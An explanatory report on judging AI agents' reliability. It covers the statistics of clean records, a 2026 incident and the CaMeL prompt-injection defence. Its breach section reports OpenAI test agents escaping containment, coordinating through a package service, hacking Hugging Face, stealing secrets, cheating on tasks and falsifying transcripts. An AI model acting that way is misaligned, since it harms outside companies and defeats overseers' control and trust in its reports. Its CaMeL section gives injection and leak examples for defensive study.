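(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean tasks, for example, a failure rate of 1 per cent is still plausible.

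The Alliance's published criteria set a minimum time at each level but no minimum number of tasks, so eight clean weeks can be much stronger evidence for an agent that completed many tasks than for one that completed few.

| Tasks a day | Clean tasks in eight weeks | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 560 | about 1 in 190 |
| 50 | 2,800 | about 1 in 930 |
| 10,000 | 560,000 | about 1 in 190,000 |

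Showing with 95% confidence that an agent's failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million tasks without a failure. An agent doing 50 tasks a day would need about 164 years to finish them. If it fails once, the total required rises to about 4.7 million tasks.

A company with many agents collects evidence faster, but it also has more chances of failure. Suppose it runs 2,000 copies of an agent, each doing 50 tasks a day, and each copy fails critically once in every 100,000 tasks on average. The fleet does 100,000 tasks a day, so the chance of at least one critical failure on a given day is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000, or 63 per cent. Any single copy has a 97 per cent chance of getting through its eight weeks without one. About 55 copies would fail and lose their promotion, and the other 1,945 would pass the incident check. All the copies have the same failure rate, so only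 luck separates those that pass from those that fail. The fleet's pooled records would show this, but an owner who promotes agents individually may miss it.

The formula also applies to security tests. None of the 720 prompt injection attempts in Trajectory Labs' test of auto mode succeeded, which gives an upper limit of about 0.4 per cent if the attempts were independent. But the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If the model always responds to a scenario the same way, the repeats add no information, n is only 72, and the limit rises to about 4 per cent. Both figures apply only to attacks drawn from the same source as those scenarios.

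### Claims too strong to test

Engineers encountered these limits when they began to rely on software in aircraft. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing by observation alone that software meets this target would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic error, or about 340 years with a thousand aircraft flying continuously.

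Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no practical amount of testing could establish such low failure rates. They also argued that having separate teams write three versions of a program, with the aircraft following the majority, does not avoid the problem. Multiplying the versions' failure rates gives a tiny number, but this is valid only if the versions fail independently, and experiments had found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Testing whether they are independent enough would take about as long as testing the combined system directly.

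Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a clean run. If the observer starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after n clean tasks the probability that the next n will also be clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or roughly one half. A clean year therefore justifies about even odds on another clean year at the same workload. Claiming much more requires good prior reasons to expect very few failures, and most of the confidence then comes from those reasons.

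Such reasons might include a careful design process or a proof, but it is hard to turn them into a full set of probabilities for every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids having to do so. The assessor states only a partial belief, then uses whichever full set of probabilities fits that belief and gives the most pessimistic answer. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions*, applied this to evidence that a program has no faults at all. If θ is the assessor's confidence that failure is impossible, then after n clean tasks the probability that the next m are clean is at least the minimum, over every possible failure rate q, of

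[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^n]

If θ is 90 per cent and the agent has completed a thousand tasks cleanly, the probability that the next thousand will also be clean is at least 97 per cent. The worst case is a q of about 1 in 1,400, which is high enough that it could plausibly cause a failure in the next thousand tasks but low enough that it could plausibly have caused none in the last thousand. If θ is 50 per cent, the lower bound falls to 83 per cent. For the next million tasks, the bound is only slightly above 90 per cent even when θ is 90 per cent, so the thousand clean tasks add almost nothing to the assessor's initial confidence.

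An owner has no comparable grounds for thinking that a language model can never make a particular mistake. She may have such grounds for an action that a monitor blocks, because a formal argument can show that the action is impossible if its assumptions hold. θ is then her confidence in those assumptions, and a clean record in use gives them some further support. That confidence is still a judgement, and the method can't establish whether 90 per cent was reasonable.

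### Where the arithmetic fails for agents

These calculations all assume that future tasks will resemble past ones, but an attacker has every reason to make them different. Suppose one letter in ten million contains a phrasing that tricks the retailer's assistant into leaking data. Ordinary customers could write for years without using that phrasing, but an attacker who discovers it will use it every time. Apostol Vassilev, a researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has reported a proof that no finite set of guardrails withstands every hostile prompt, according to Woodruff. That means a successful attack always exists, but not that anyone can find it easily. Failed attempts by skilled people are therefore still evidence of security, and much stronger evidence than the same number of ordinary letters handled without a leak.

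The agent changes too. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that evidence may expire whenever the owner changes the model, a prompt, a tool or a policy, and that the owner must then retest whatever the change affects. If owners apply this rule strictly, few agents will build long records. An agent needs at least 14 weeks to climb the Alliance's ladder from Intern to Principal. If each new model restarts the evaluation, as RuleMesh describes, an agent whose vendor replaces the model every 13 weeks will never reach the top. The owner could keep the old model, but would miss any improvements in resistance to attack.

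A clean record is weaker evidence after a promotion, because the agent is given a task it hasn't done before. An Intern that cannot delete files will have no wrongful deletions on its record, however it would behave with that permission. Suppose the retailer's assistant, as a Junior, proposes a refund of £5,000 on a £50 order. A clerk rejects it, and the mistake counts as one rejection within the 5 per cent allowance. Once the assistant is a Senior, the same mistake costs £5,000 unless an enforced cap stops the payment.

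Copies of an agent also tend to fail together. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running on the same model made many of the same errors, as Butler and Finelli's separately written programs did. If two agents each miss one bad payment in a thousand, having one check the other reduces the misses to one in a million only if their errors are independent. If both run on the same model, the rate could be close to one in a thousand. If one unusual message defeats all 2,000 copies in the fleet, there will be more days without a failure than if the copies failed independently, but when a failure does occur, it could involve the whole fleet.

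The size of the harm matters as well as its frequency. When harm is heavy-tailed (a few rare events account for most of the total), a long record of small losses reveals little about the average loss. After 300,000 clean tasks, the upper limit on the failure rate is one in 100,000. If each failure costs £50, the expected loss is at most a twentieth of a penny per task. If a failure exposes the whole customer database and costs £10 million, the expected loss could be as high as £100 per task.

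A clean record may also contain failures that nobody noticed. A wrong refund shows up in the retailer's accounts, but a leaked letter may leave no sign there. Pan and colleagues point out that a count of incidents gives no failure rate unless someone also recorded how many tasks the agents did.

### Twelve measures of reliability

An owner can learn more from each task by recording how the agent behaved as well as whether it succeeded. Rabanser and colleagues proposed twelve metrics in four groups and applied them to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling tasks, and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench, in which agents change bookings and issue refunds. Each agent attempted each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were.

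| Group | What the metrics measure | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, mix of actions, order of actions and cost | Outcomes varied between runs, and agents chose similar actions in different orders |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool faults, changed formats and reworded instructions | Most models coped with faults and formats, but many were sensitive to rewording |
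| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a score combining both | The match improved in newer models, but on GAIA the separation did not |
| Safety | How often agents broke set constraints, and how severe the violations were | Newer models broke them less often, and severe violations were rare |

Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Accuracy rose faster, but two agents with the same accuracy can be very different to supervise. The metric for consistent outcomes averages (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the share of runs on a given task that succeed. An agent that always solves the same four-fifths of its tasks and always fails the rest scores 1. An agent that solves every task four times out of five has the same 80 per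 cent accuracy but scores 0.36. The owner of the consistent agent can find the tasks it fails and give them to a person, whereas the other agent could fail on any task.

Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score because an average would hide the risk from an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent. On τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. A language model judged the violations, so its errors affect the results.

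The study is also far too small to support claims about rare disasters, and it excluded deliberate attacks. If an agent committed no violations on 26 tasks run five times each, the upper limit on its violation rate would be 2.3 per cent if the runs were independent, and 11 per cent if the repeats added no information. The researchers suggest minimum scores before an agent moves from a sandboxed pilot to real work, with higher requirements for greater autonomy, but they warn against treating a good score as sufficient.

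### The normalisation of deviance

Owners can also misread the records they have. Johann Rehberger, who found a way past auto mode's classifier, argues this in Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He took the term "normalization of deviance" from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights. Because those flights returned safely, NASA gradually accepted damage that its design did not allow for.

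The Challenger accident happened on the 25th shuttle flight. By the formula above, the 24 safe flights before it were consistent with a loss rate of almost 12 per cent. Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that NASA's managers put the risk at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The shuttle's record also included damaged seals, a warning that a count of safe landings left out.

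Rehberger sees the same pattern in companies that let a model's output trigger important actions, find that it usually goes well, and then drop human review because "it worked last time". He writes that they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Altman's two hours with Codex fit this description well. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes Rehberger's passage with approval. Willison had been worrying that nobody would take prompt injection seriously until it caused a headline-grabbing loss.

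The argument explains how people can become overconfident, but it doesn't show that every relaxation of control is a mistake. Someone who stops checking an agent's spelling after a thousand clean documents has evidence to support that decision. NASA's error was to keep reclassifying evidence of danger as normal. The Agentic Trust Framework offers some protection against this error because it fixes the criteria in advance, requires sign-off and reduces autonomy after an incident. But its incident check cannot distinguish an agent that resisted attacks from one that nobody attacked. An owner could reduce this problem by counting near misses as agent failures, such as when an agent follows an injected instruction until a monitor blocks it.

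### Choices that a policy leaves open

The best argument for using records is that they are the only evidence on some questions. The retailer's policy allows refunds of up to £50, but it doesn't determine which complaints deserve one. One assistant could pay only genuine claims while another with identical permissions pays everyone who asks, and both would satisfy every property proved about the monitor. Sato similarly argues, in an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, that two agents with identical credentials look the same to an authorisation system and only the log of their behaviour distinguishes them. The draft, which has no formal standing, proposes measuring five properties of that behaviour across sessions and using them to recommend how much authority an agent should have.

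Records are also good enough where mistakes cost little. Suppose the assistant has handled 1,000 refunds correctly under a clerk's review. The upper limit on its error rate is 0.3 per cent, so with a £50 cap the expected loss is at most 15p per refund. A clerk on £15 an hour who spends two minutes on each refund costs 50p, so the retailer saves money by ending the review even if the error rate is at its upper limit. This calculation assumes that the assistant cannot lift the cap and that customers continue to behave as before. Their behaviour may change if one of them discovers a phrase that always produces a refund and posts it online. A limit on total refunds per day, which the manager's policy lacked, would contain that loss while somebody investigated.

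The retailer cannot do a similar calculation for customers' letters, because it cannot recall a leaked letter and may not know about the leak. This counts against giving an agent a single level of autonomy for all its tasks. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields from banking to defence and concluded that a single maturity scale hides the differences that matter. Two of the researchers had previously proposed such a scale. In their new model, more autonomy is not necessarily better, and the right level depends on whether an organisation's checks suit the authority it has granted. The retailer could treat its assistant as a Senior for small refunds and keep it a Junior for larger ones. However long the assistant's clean record, the mail system could still block any message that sends one customer's letters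 to an outside address.

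## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No human attacker directed them. One of the two models involved was already a commercial product, and OpenAI had put both behind a boundary it expected to hold. The case is therefore relevant to both track records and enforced limits.

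Most of what outsiders know comes from two reports published on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers its own systems and response. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 agent transcripts. The scope they agreed with OpenAI excluded how well its safeguards worked, so the claims about safeguards below are OpenAI's own.

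### The intended boundary

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must attack a piece of software through one specified vulnerability. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its products and left out the products' usual instructions and automatic review. It relied on isolation instead. Each agent worked in its own container, a closed-off computing environment, and separate network controls were supposed to keep it off the internet. The agents were also supposed to have no contact with one another.

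But the agents still needed to install software packages, so OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package storage service made by JFrog. It fetched packages from outside and passed them to the agents, many of which used the same credential to reach it.

The isolation had started to fail two months earlier, during training. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the package service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began to reply.

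| Date | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through a flaw in the package service | An internal team noticed messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service | On-call staff traced an alert to the evaluation and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found the takeover, rebuilt the service and withdrew the shared credential |
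| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again within a day of restarting | None |
| 10–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | None |
| 19 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | Staff investigated an alert and began stopping the evaluation |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* emphasised that staff had several chances to stop this. The staff who responded on 27 June knew that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network. But according to OpenAI, when the leaders responsible for incident response dealt with the takeover a week later, they did not know about the message board or what the messages between agents meant. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

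### What the agents wanted

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 found the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 joined the attack. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was commercially available.

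Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the specified vulnerability could not produce the required answer. They soon found another way to generate the answers, but believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check for this kind of cheating, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

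The agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used a customer's application at Modal, a cloud computing company, and someone's account at another service. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. Inside OpenAI, agents read 956 stored secrets on 19 July, including credentials for its security monitoring tool's sensors.

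The attack on Hugging Face died down largely because many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same time early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues could not determine why they stopped. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

### The package service as part of the trusted computing base

OpenAI wanted to mediate every connection from a container to the outside world, and its network controls blocked direct ones. On 9 July an agent that had taken control of the machine beneath its sandbox tried to reach the internet, and the controls blocked it. It then got out through the package service, which was allowed to make outside connections so that it could fetch packages. The service was a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler, because it used its own permission to carry out the agent's request. The network controls checked only that permission, not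 where the request came from.

The package service was therefore part of the trusted computing base for OpenAI's isolation, but it met none of Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor. Agents tampered with it, taking administrator control in June and again in July. They could use it to make outside requests without an effective check on their destination. It was also a large, general-purpose product with several flaws unknown to both OpenAI and JFrog, so nobody had analysed it completely.

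Fixing those flaws would not have been enough to stop the agents from passing messages between containers. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could write messages using only the minimal permissions they needed to install packages. As the researchers understood it, Artifactory is not explicitly designed to stop its users from communicating. This may explain why the agents found another way to leave notes after OpenAI blocked the methods it knew about in July. A fixed, read-only collection of approved packages, with no outside connection of its own, would have closed both routes, although agents could not have installed any package outside it. OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from its research containers.

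OpenAI describes several layers of control but no proof that these layers isolated the agents, so the breach does not refute a formal argument. Such a proof would have had to assume that the package service only delivers packages. Writing this assumption down would have given a reviewer something specific to check, and the messages in May had already shown it to be false. But a reviewer in April might well have accepted it, and the agents would then have got out despite a valid proof.

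*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* considers the objection that the breach might show that sufficiently capable agents will escape any system built to confine them. The paper identifies three failures. Blocking direct connections did not achieve complete mediation, because the package service could make requests on the agents' behalf. The service's shared storage let information flow between runs that should have been separate. Access meant for fetching packages let agents make arbitrary internet requests, which violated least privilege. The paper concludes that the breach does not show containment to be inherently ineffective, and that designers need to apply these principles across the whole boundary, including shared services and indirect paths.

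This defence is hard to refute, because a defender of containment can attribute any escape to an incomplete implementation. The paper's better argument is that removing a permission from an explicit policy cannot allow something that was previously forbidden, if the policy's meaning is fixed and enforcement is correct. Further training offers no such assurance. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and took actions without asking for permission, according to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. However, OpenAI lacked correct enforcement in July, and the paper acknowledges that it is difficult to achieve when containment depends on large, general-purpose services.

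### What the agents' record was worth

GPT-5.6 Sol's commercial use did not show OpenAI how the model would behave in this test, because customers use it with safeguards and instructions that the test left out, and usually for tasks that have a solution. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI added the instructions and surrounding software from Codex. Agents then compromised systems outside their task at less than 1 per cent of the rate in the test setup. Codex's automatic review would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs that OpenAI checked. If these results hold up, a good record with customers is evidence about the model and its safeguards together, and is much weaker evidence about the model once its owner removes the safeguards.

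Task difficulty also mattered. OpenAI's tests contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. An agent could build a long clean record on solvable tasks without facing the situation in which these agents started to cheat.

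The research model is a weaker example of good behaviour failing to carry over, because only a few OpenAI staff had used it and it had little record in ordinary use. Its training record, however, was alarming. When OpenAI reviewed the agents' reasoning, it found that cheating and attempts to probe forbidden infrastructure had increased during the training runs that produced the model. Anyone who read those transcripts carefully in June would have had good reason to keep the model away from a shared service. This supports using records, at least as a reason to refuse access.

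A list of test scores would have given the opposite impression. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored and copied it, and the training process rewarded the copy as a success. If an owner promotes agents based on their scores, cheating like this will count in the agents' favour.

The agents also tampered with their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of them contained falsified tool calls, in which the transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. All the cases they found were small tests, aimed at fooling the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI wrote that none of the manipulation it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. That is difficult to reconcile with the altered outputs in transcripts OpenAI supplied, unless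 the two reports refer to different logs. Either way, a track record is poor evidence if the agent can edit it, so it needs some of the same protection as a reference monitor.

Limited use can still expose problems while keeping harm to an acceptable level. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a trial in which staff used a long-running model internally and saw failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, then restored limited use. The trial served the purpose of a probationary period in the Agentic Trust Framework.

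### A tighter boundary, and another escape

After the breach, OpenAI put high-risk code in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on the latest models it intended to deploy. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This reverses the default of 27 June, when responders confirmed odd activity but let the evaluation continue.

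When OpenAI replayed the July activity through the new monitoring, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the system after studying the same incident.

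On 20 September, a model in training got through the new boundary. It used a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to gain limited access to the internet. The monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. In July, the alert that led OpenAI to stop the agents had come 11 days after they got back onto the internet. After the September breach, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Detection limited the September escape, but an agent can send out a password in much less than 15 minutes.

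Other developers' boundaries have also failed. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* notes that Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude had breached three companies during testing. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that the evaluations were misconfigured. That suggests mistakes in setting up the boundary, as with OpenAI's DNS settings in September, whereas the agents in the Hugging Face breach exploited unknown flaws in a component that the boundary depended on. An owner can look for a misconfiguration by comparing the system with its intended settings, but this will not reveal a flaw in a correctly configured component.

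### Safety cases

On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning built around alignment training, containment and monitoring. It described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" that it was working towards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries. A developer states a claim, such as "no agent in this training run can reach an outside system", breaks it into smaller claims, and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each. A proof about a network control could support one smaller claim and test results could support another, so a safety case can combine formal models with track records.

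*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes four kinds of argument that an advanced AI system is safe. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, or that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause harm. The fourth kind, for much more powerful systems, relies on deference to credible AI advisers. A developer who relies on control measures has to show that they work, but one who relies on trustworthiness needs evidence of how the model behaves, which brings back the problems with the model's record.

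Several of OpenAI's guidelines address failures seen in July. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should attack every service a model could touch during training, keep transcripts in storage that nobody can rewrite, and have the monitoring pause a run automatically before it causes harm. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how staff or customers use finished models. OpenAI also acknowledged that it would be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, was unsure whether the proposal would be enough, but thought implementing it fully would be a large improvement.

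By 18 November, OpenAI was saying that it had introduced a safety case process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to customers. It rules out live internet access during frontier training and acknowledges that sandboxing alone cannot contain highly capable models. OpenAI relies most on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls once the model has wider access. OpenAI carries out the safety reviews itself, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

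Multiple layers of security help most when they fail independently, and in July they did not. The agents that broke through OpenAI's containment also obtained credentials for its monitoring sensors. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, which could make the layers more likely to fail together. Wijk and colleagues had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, and found that it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. A safety case that relies on one model to watch another needs evidence that the reviewer will not simply accept the other model's justifications.

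## CaMeL: keeping untrusted text out of the plan

A model that reviews another model's work can be swayed by the text it reviews. CaMeL avoids this problem when planning a task because the model that decides which tools to call never reads mail, files or web pages. An instruction hidden there therefore cannot reach it. Ordinary software tracks where the untrusted text goes and checks each tool call against a policy. Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*.

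### The dual-model pattern

CaMeL builds on Willison's proposal in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the designer assumes it could turn hostile at any moment. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes work between the two.

If a user asks for a summary of her latest email, the privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`, then to have the quarantined model summarise `$VAR1`. The controller stores the summary as `$VAR2`, and the privileged model tells it to display `$VAR2`. The privileged model sees only the variable names, except when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list, such as "complaint" or "order". The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the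 privileged model, because an attacker cannot fit an instruction into a listed answer.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model removes its protection. Hostile text could still persuade the user to, for example, paste private data into a website.

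The DeepMind paper identified another weakness, which Willison described in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A user asks her assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, and the quarantined model extracts the address. But an attacker who has edited the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The planned steps then run unchanged and send the document to the attacker.

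### The parts of CaMeL

CaMeL keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, an extension of the design, describe its parts:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and writes a program for the whole task in a restricted version of Python.
2. The program calls the reading model like a function, to extract a value of a stated type, such as an email address, from untrusted text.
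3. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. For each value, it records the sources and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their sources.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a Python function that examines the call, its arguments and their records. The function returns allow or deny, with a reason.

The DeepMind paper calls these records capabilities. They are information used by the policy and, unlike Hardy's capabilities, do not themselves permit anything.

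The design can also protect the user's privacy. The planning model needs to be highly capable, but it receives only the user's request. Reading the user's mail and files is easier than planning, so a smaller model on the user's own computer may be able to do it. The company that supplies the planning model would then never receive that data.

### Sending Bob the document

A simplified program for the request about Bob could look like this:

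```
notes    = read_file("meeting notes")
doc_name = ask_reader("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes, Text)
address  = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes, EmailAddress)
document = fetch_file(doc_name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Suppose the attacker has replaced Bob's address in the notes with his own. When the program reaches its last line, the interpreter holds these records:

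| Value | Content | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| `notes` | The edited notes | Notes file (untrusted) | User, Bob |
| `doc_name` | "Q3 budget" | Notes file, reading model | User, Bob |
| `address` | The attacker's address | Notes file, reading model | User, Bob |
| `document` | The budget | Company drive, and the sources of `doc_name` | User, Bob |

Suppose the policy for `send_email` requires the recipient to already have permission to read everything in the message. The attacker's address does not belong to a permitted reader of the budget, so the policy denies the call. If nobody had edited the notes, the address would be Bob's and the email would go out. A stricter policy could require the address to come from a trusted source. This would also stop the attack, but it would delay the legitimate request, because Bob's real address comes from the same untrusted notes.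 The system could then ask the user to confirm the address.

The attacker might instead leave the address alone and change the name of the document. If he changes it to the salary file, the policy denies the call because Bob isn't allowed to read that file. But if he changes it to an old draft of the budget that Bob is allowed to read, the policy allows the call and Bob gets the wrong document.

### What CaMeL guarantees

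CaMeL offers two kinds of protection. The first is control-flow integrity, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines as the property that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted text can affect which of the plan's branches the program takes, but it cannot add a new one. The second is a policy that every tool call must satisfy, which limits what an attacker can do by changing values. Both rest on the assumptions that the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, that the interpreter records sources correctly, and that the policy expresses what the owner wants.

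Both protections hold even if the attacker completely controls the reading model. However, the planning model has to write a sensible plan, because control-flow integrity is of little use if the plan allows everything. Garby, Gordon and Sands found an example when they ran CaMeL with its policies switched off (*The LLMbda Calculus*, 2026). The user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and the planning model wrote a loop with a branch for each tool. Whoever wrote the file could then choose any tool, even though the program never left its plan.

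Neither protection ensures that the content is true. If the user asks for a summary of a supplier's report, an instruction hidden in the report can make the reading model return a false summary, which the user may act on. If she asks the agent to pay a bill from a file and an attacker has replaced the file, the payment goes to the attacker unless a policy forbids taking account details from untrusted files. The DeepMind paper places this attack outside its threat model.

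The interpreter can also miss a flow of information. Garby and colleagues give an example, adapted here, in which a program reveals whether a secret bank balance exceeds a threshold:

```
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(outsider, "rich!")
```

When a branch depends on a secret, CaMeL marks a variable as secret only if the program runs an assignment to it in that branch. If the balance is high, the third line assigns to `tmp`, which CaMeL marks as secret. The fourth line skips its assignment, so `rich` stays public and the email goes out. If the balance is low, no email goes out. The outsider therefore learns something about the balance from a variable that CaMeL marks as public.

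Another leak comes from the loop that reruns failed programs, because the interpreter doesn't track it. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. A four-digit PIN would take about 14 yes-or-no answers. An attacker whose text reaches only the reading model cannot write such programs, so these leaks matter most if the planning model misbehaves or accidentally writes a program with the same flaw. Garby and colleagues also found a simpler error that could affect an ordinary plan. Inserting an untrusted value into text made the result count as trusted.

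The DeepMind paper also acknowledges that people must write and maintain the policies, and that requests for confirmation can cause approval fatigue. In the example, a tired user could approve the attacker's address without noticing that it wasn't Bob's. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, was nervous about any design that makes ordinary users think about security policies.

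CaMeL's policies also check calls one at a time, as they happen, so rules about the whole task are awkward to express. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team's rule that an agent may cut a computer off from the network only after the incident team approves. CaMeLoT translates the program into a model of all its possible paths and checks the rule before any tool runs. If a path breaks the rule, the checker returns it to the planning model as feedback for a new plan. Rules that depend on actual values still can't be checked until the program runs, and CaMeLoT can reject safe plans because it simplifies loops.

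### Results on AgentDojo

Most published results for CaMeL come from the benchmark in *AgentDojo* (2024). It has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack environments, and places injections where outside text would appear, such as in the body of an email. After the agent runs, a program inspects the environment to see whether the agent achieved the user's goal, the attacker's goal or both, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains. The original benchmark had 629 attack cases, and a later version has 949.

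On GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, CaMeL completed 53.6 per cent of tasks when no attack was present, and no attack succeeded. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), by Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, takes these figures from the DeepMind team's published results. In its own runs, GPT-4o without a defence completed 83.0 per cent of tasks, and 57.7 per cent of attacks succeeded. Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so this compares two different sets of runs. Under attack, GPT-4o completed 54.5 per cent of tasks with CaMeL and 50.0 per cent without it. CaMeL's median task used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

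Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on newer models, using only the banking tasks. They kept the two-model structure in both conditions, so their comparison shows what the policies add.

| Model | Tasks completed, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on | Successful attacks, policies off | Successful attacks, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 66.7% | 37.5% | 1 of 240 | 0 of 231 |
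| MiMo-v2.5 (Xiaomi) | 70.8% | 37.5% | 4 of 382 | 0 of 357 |

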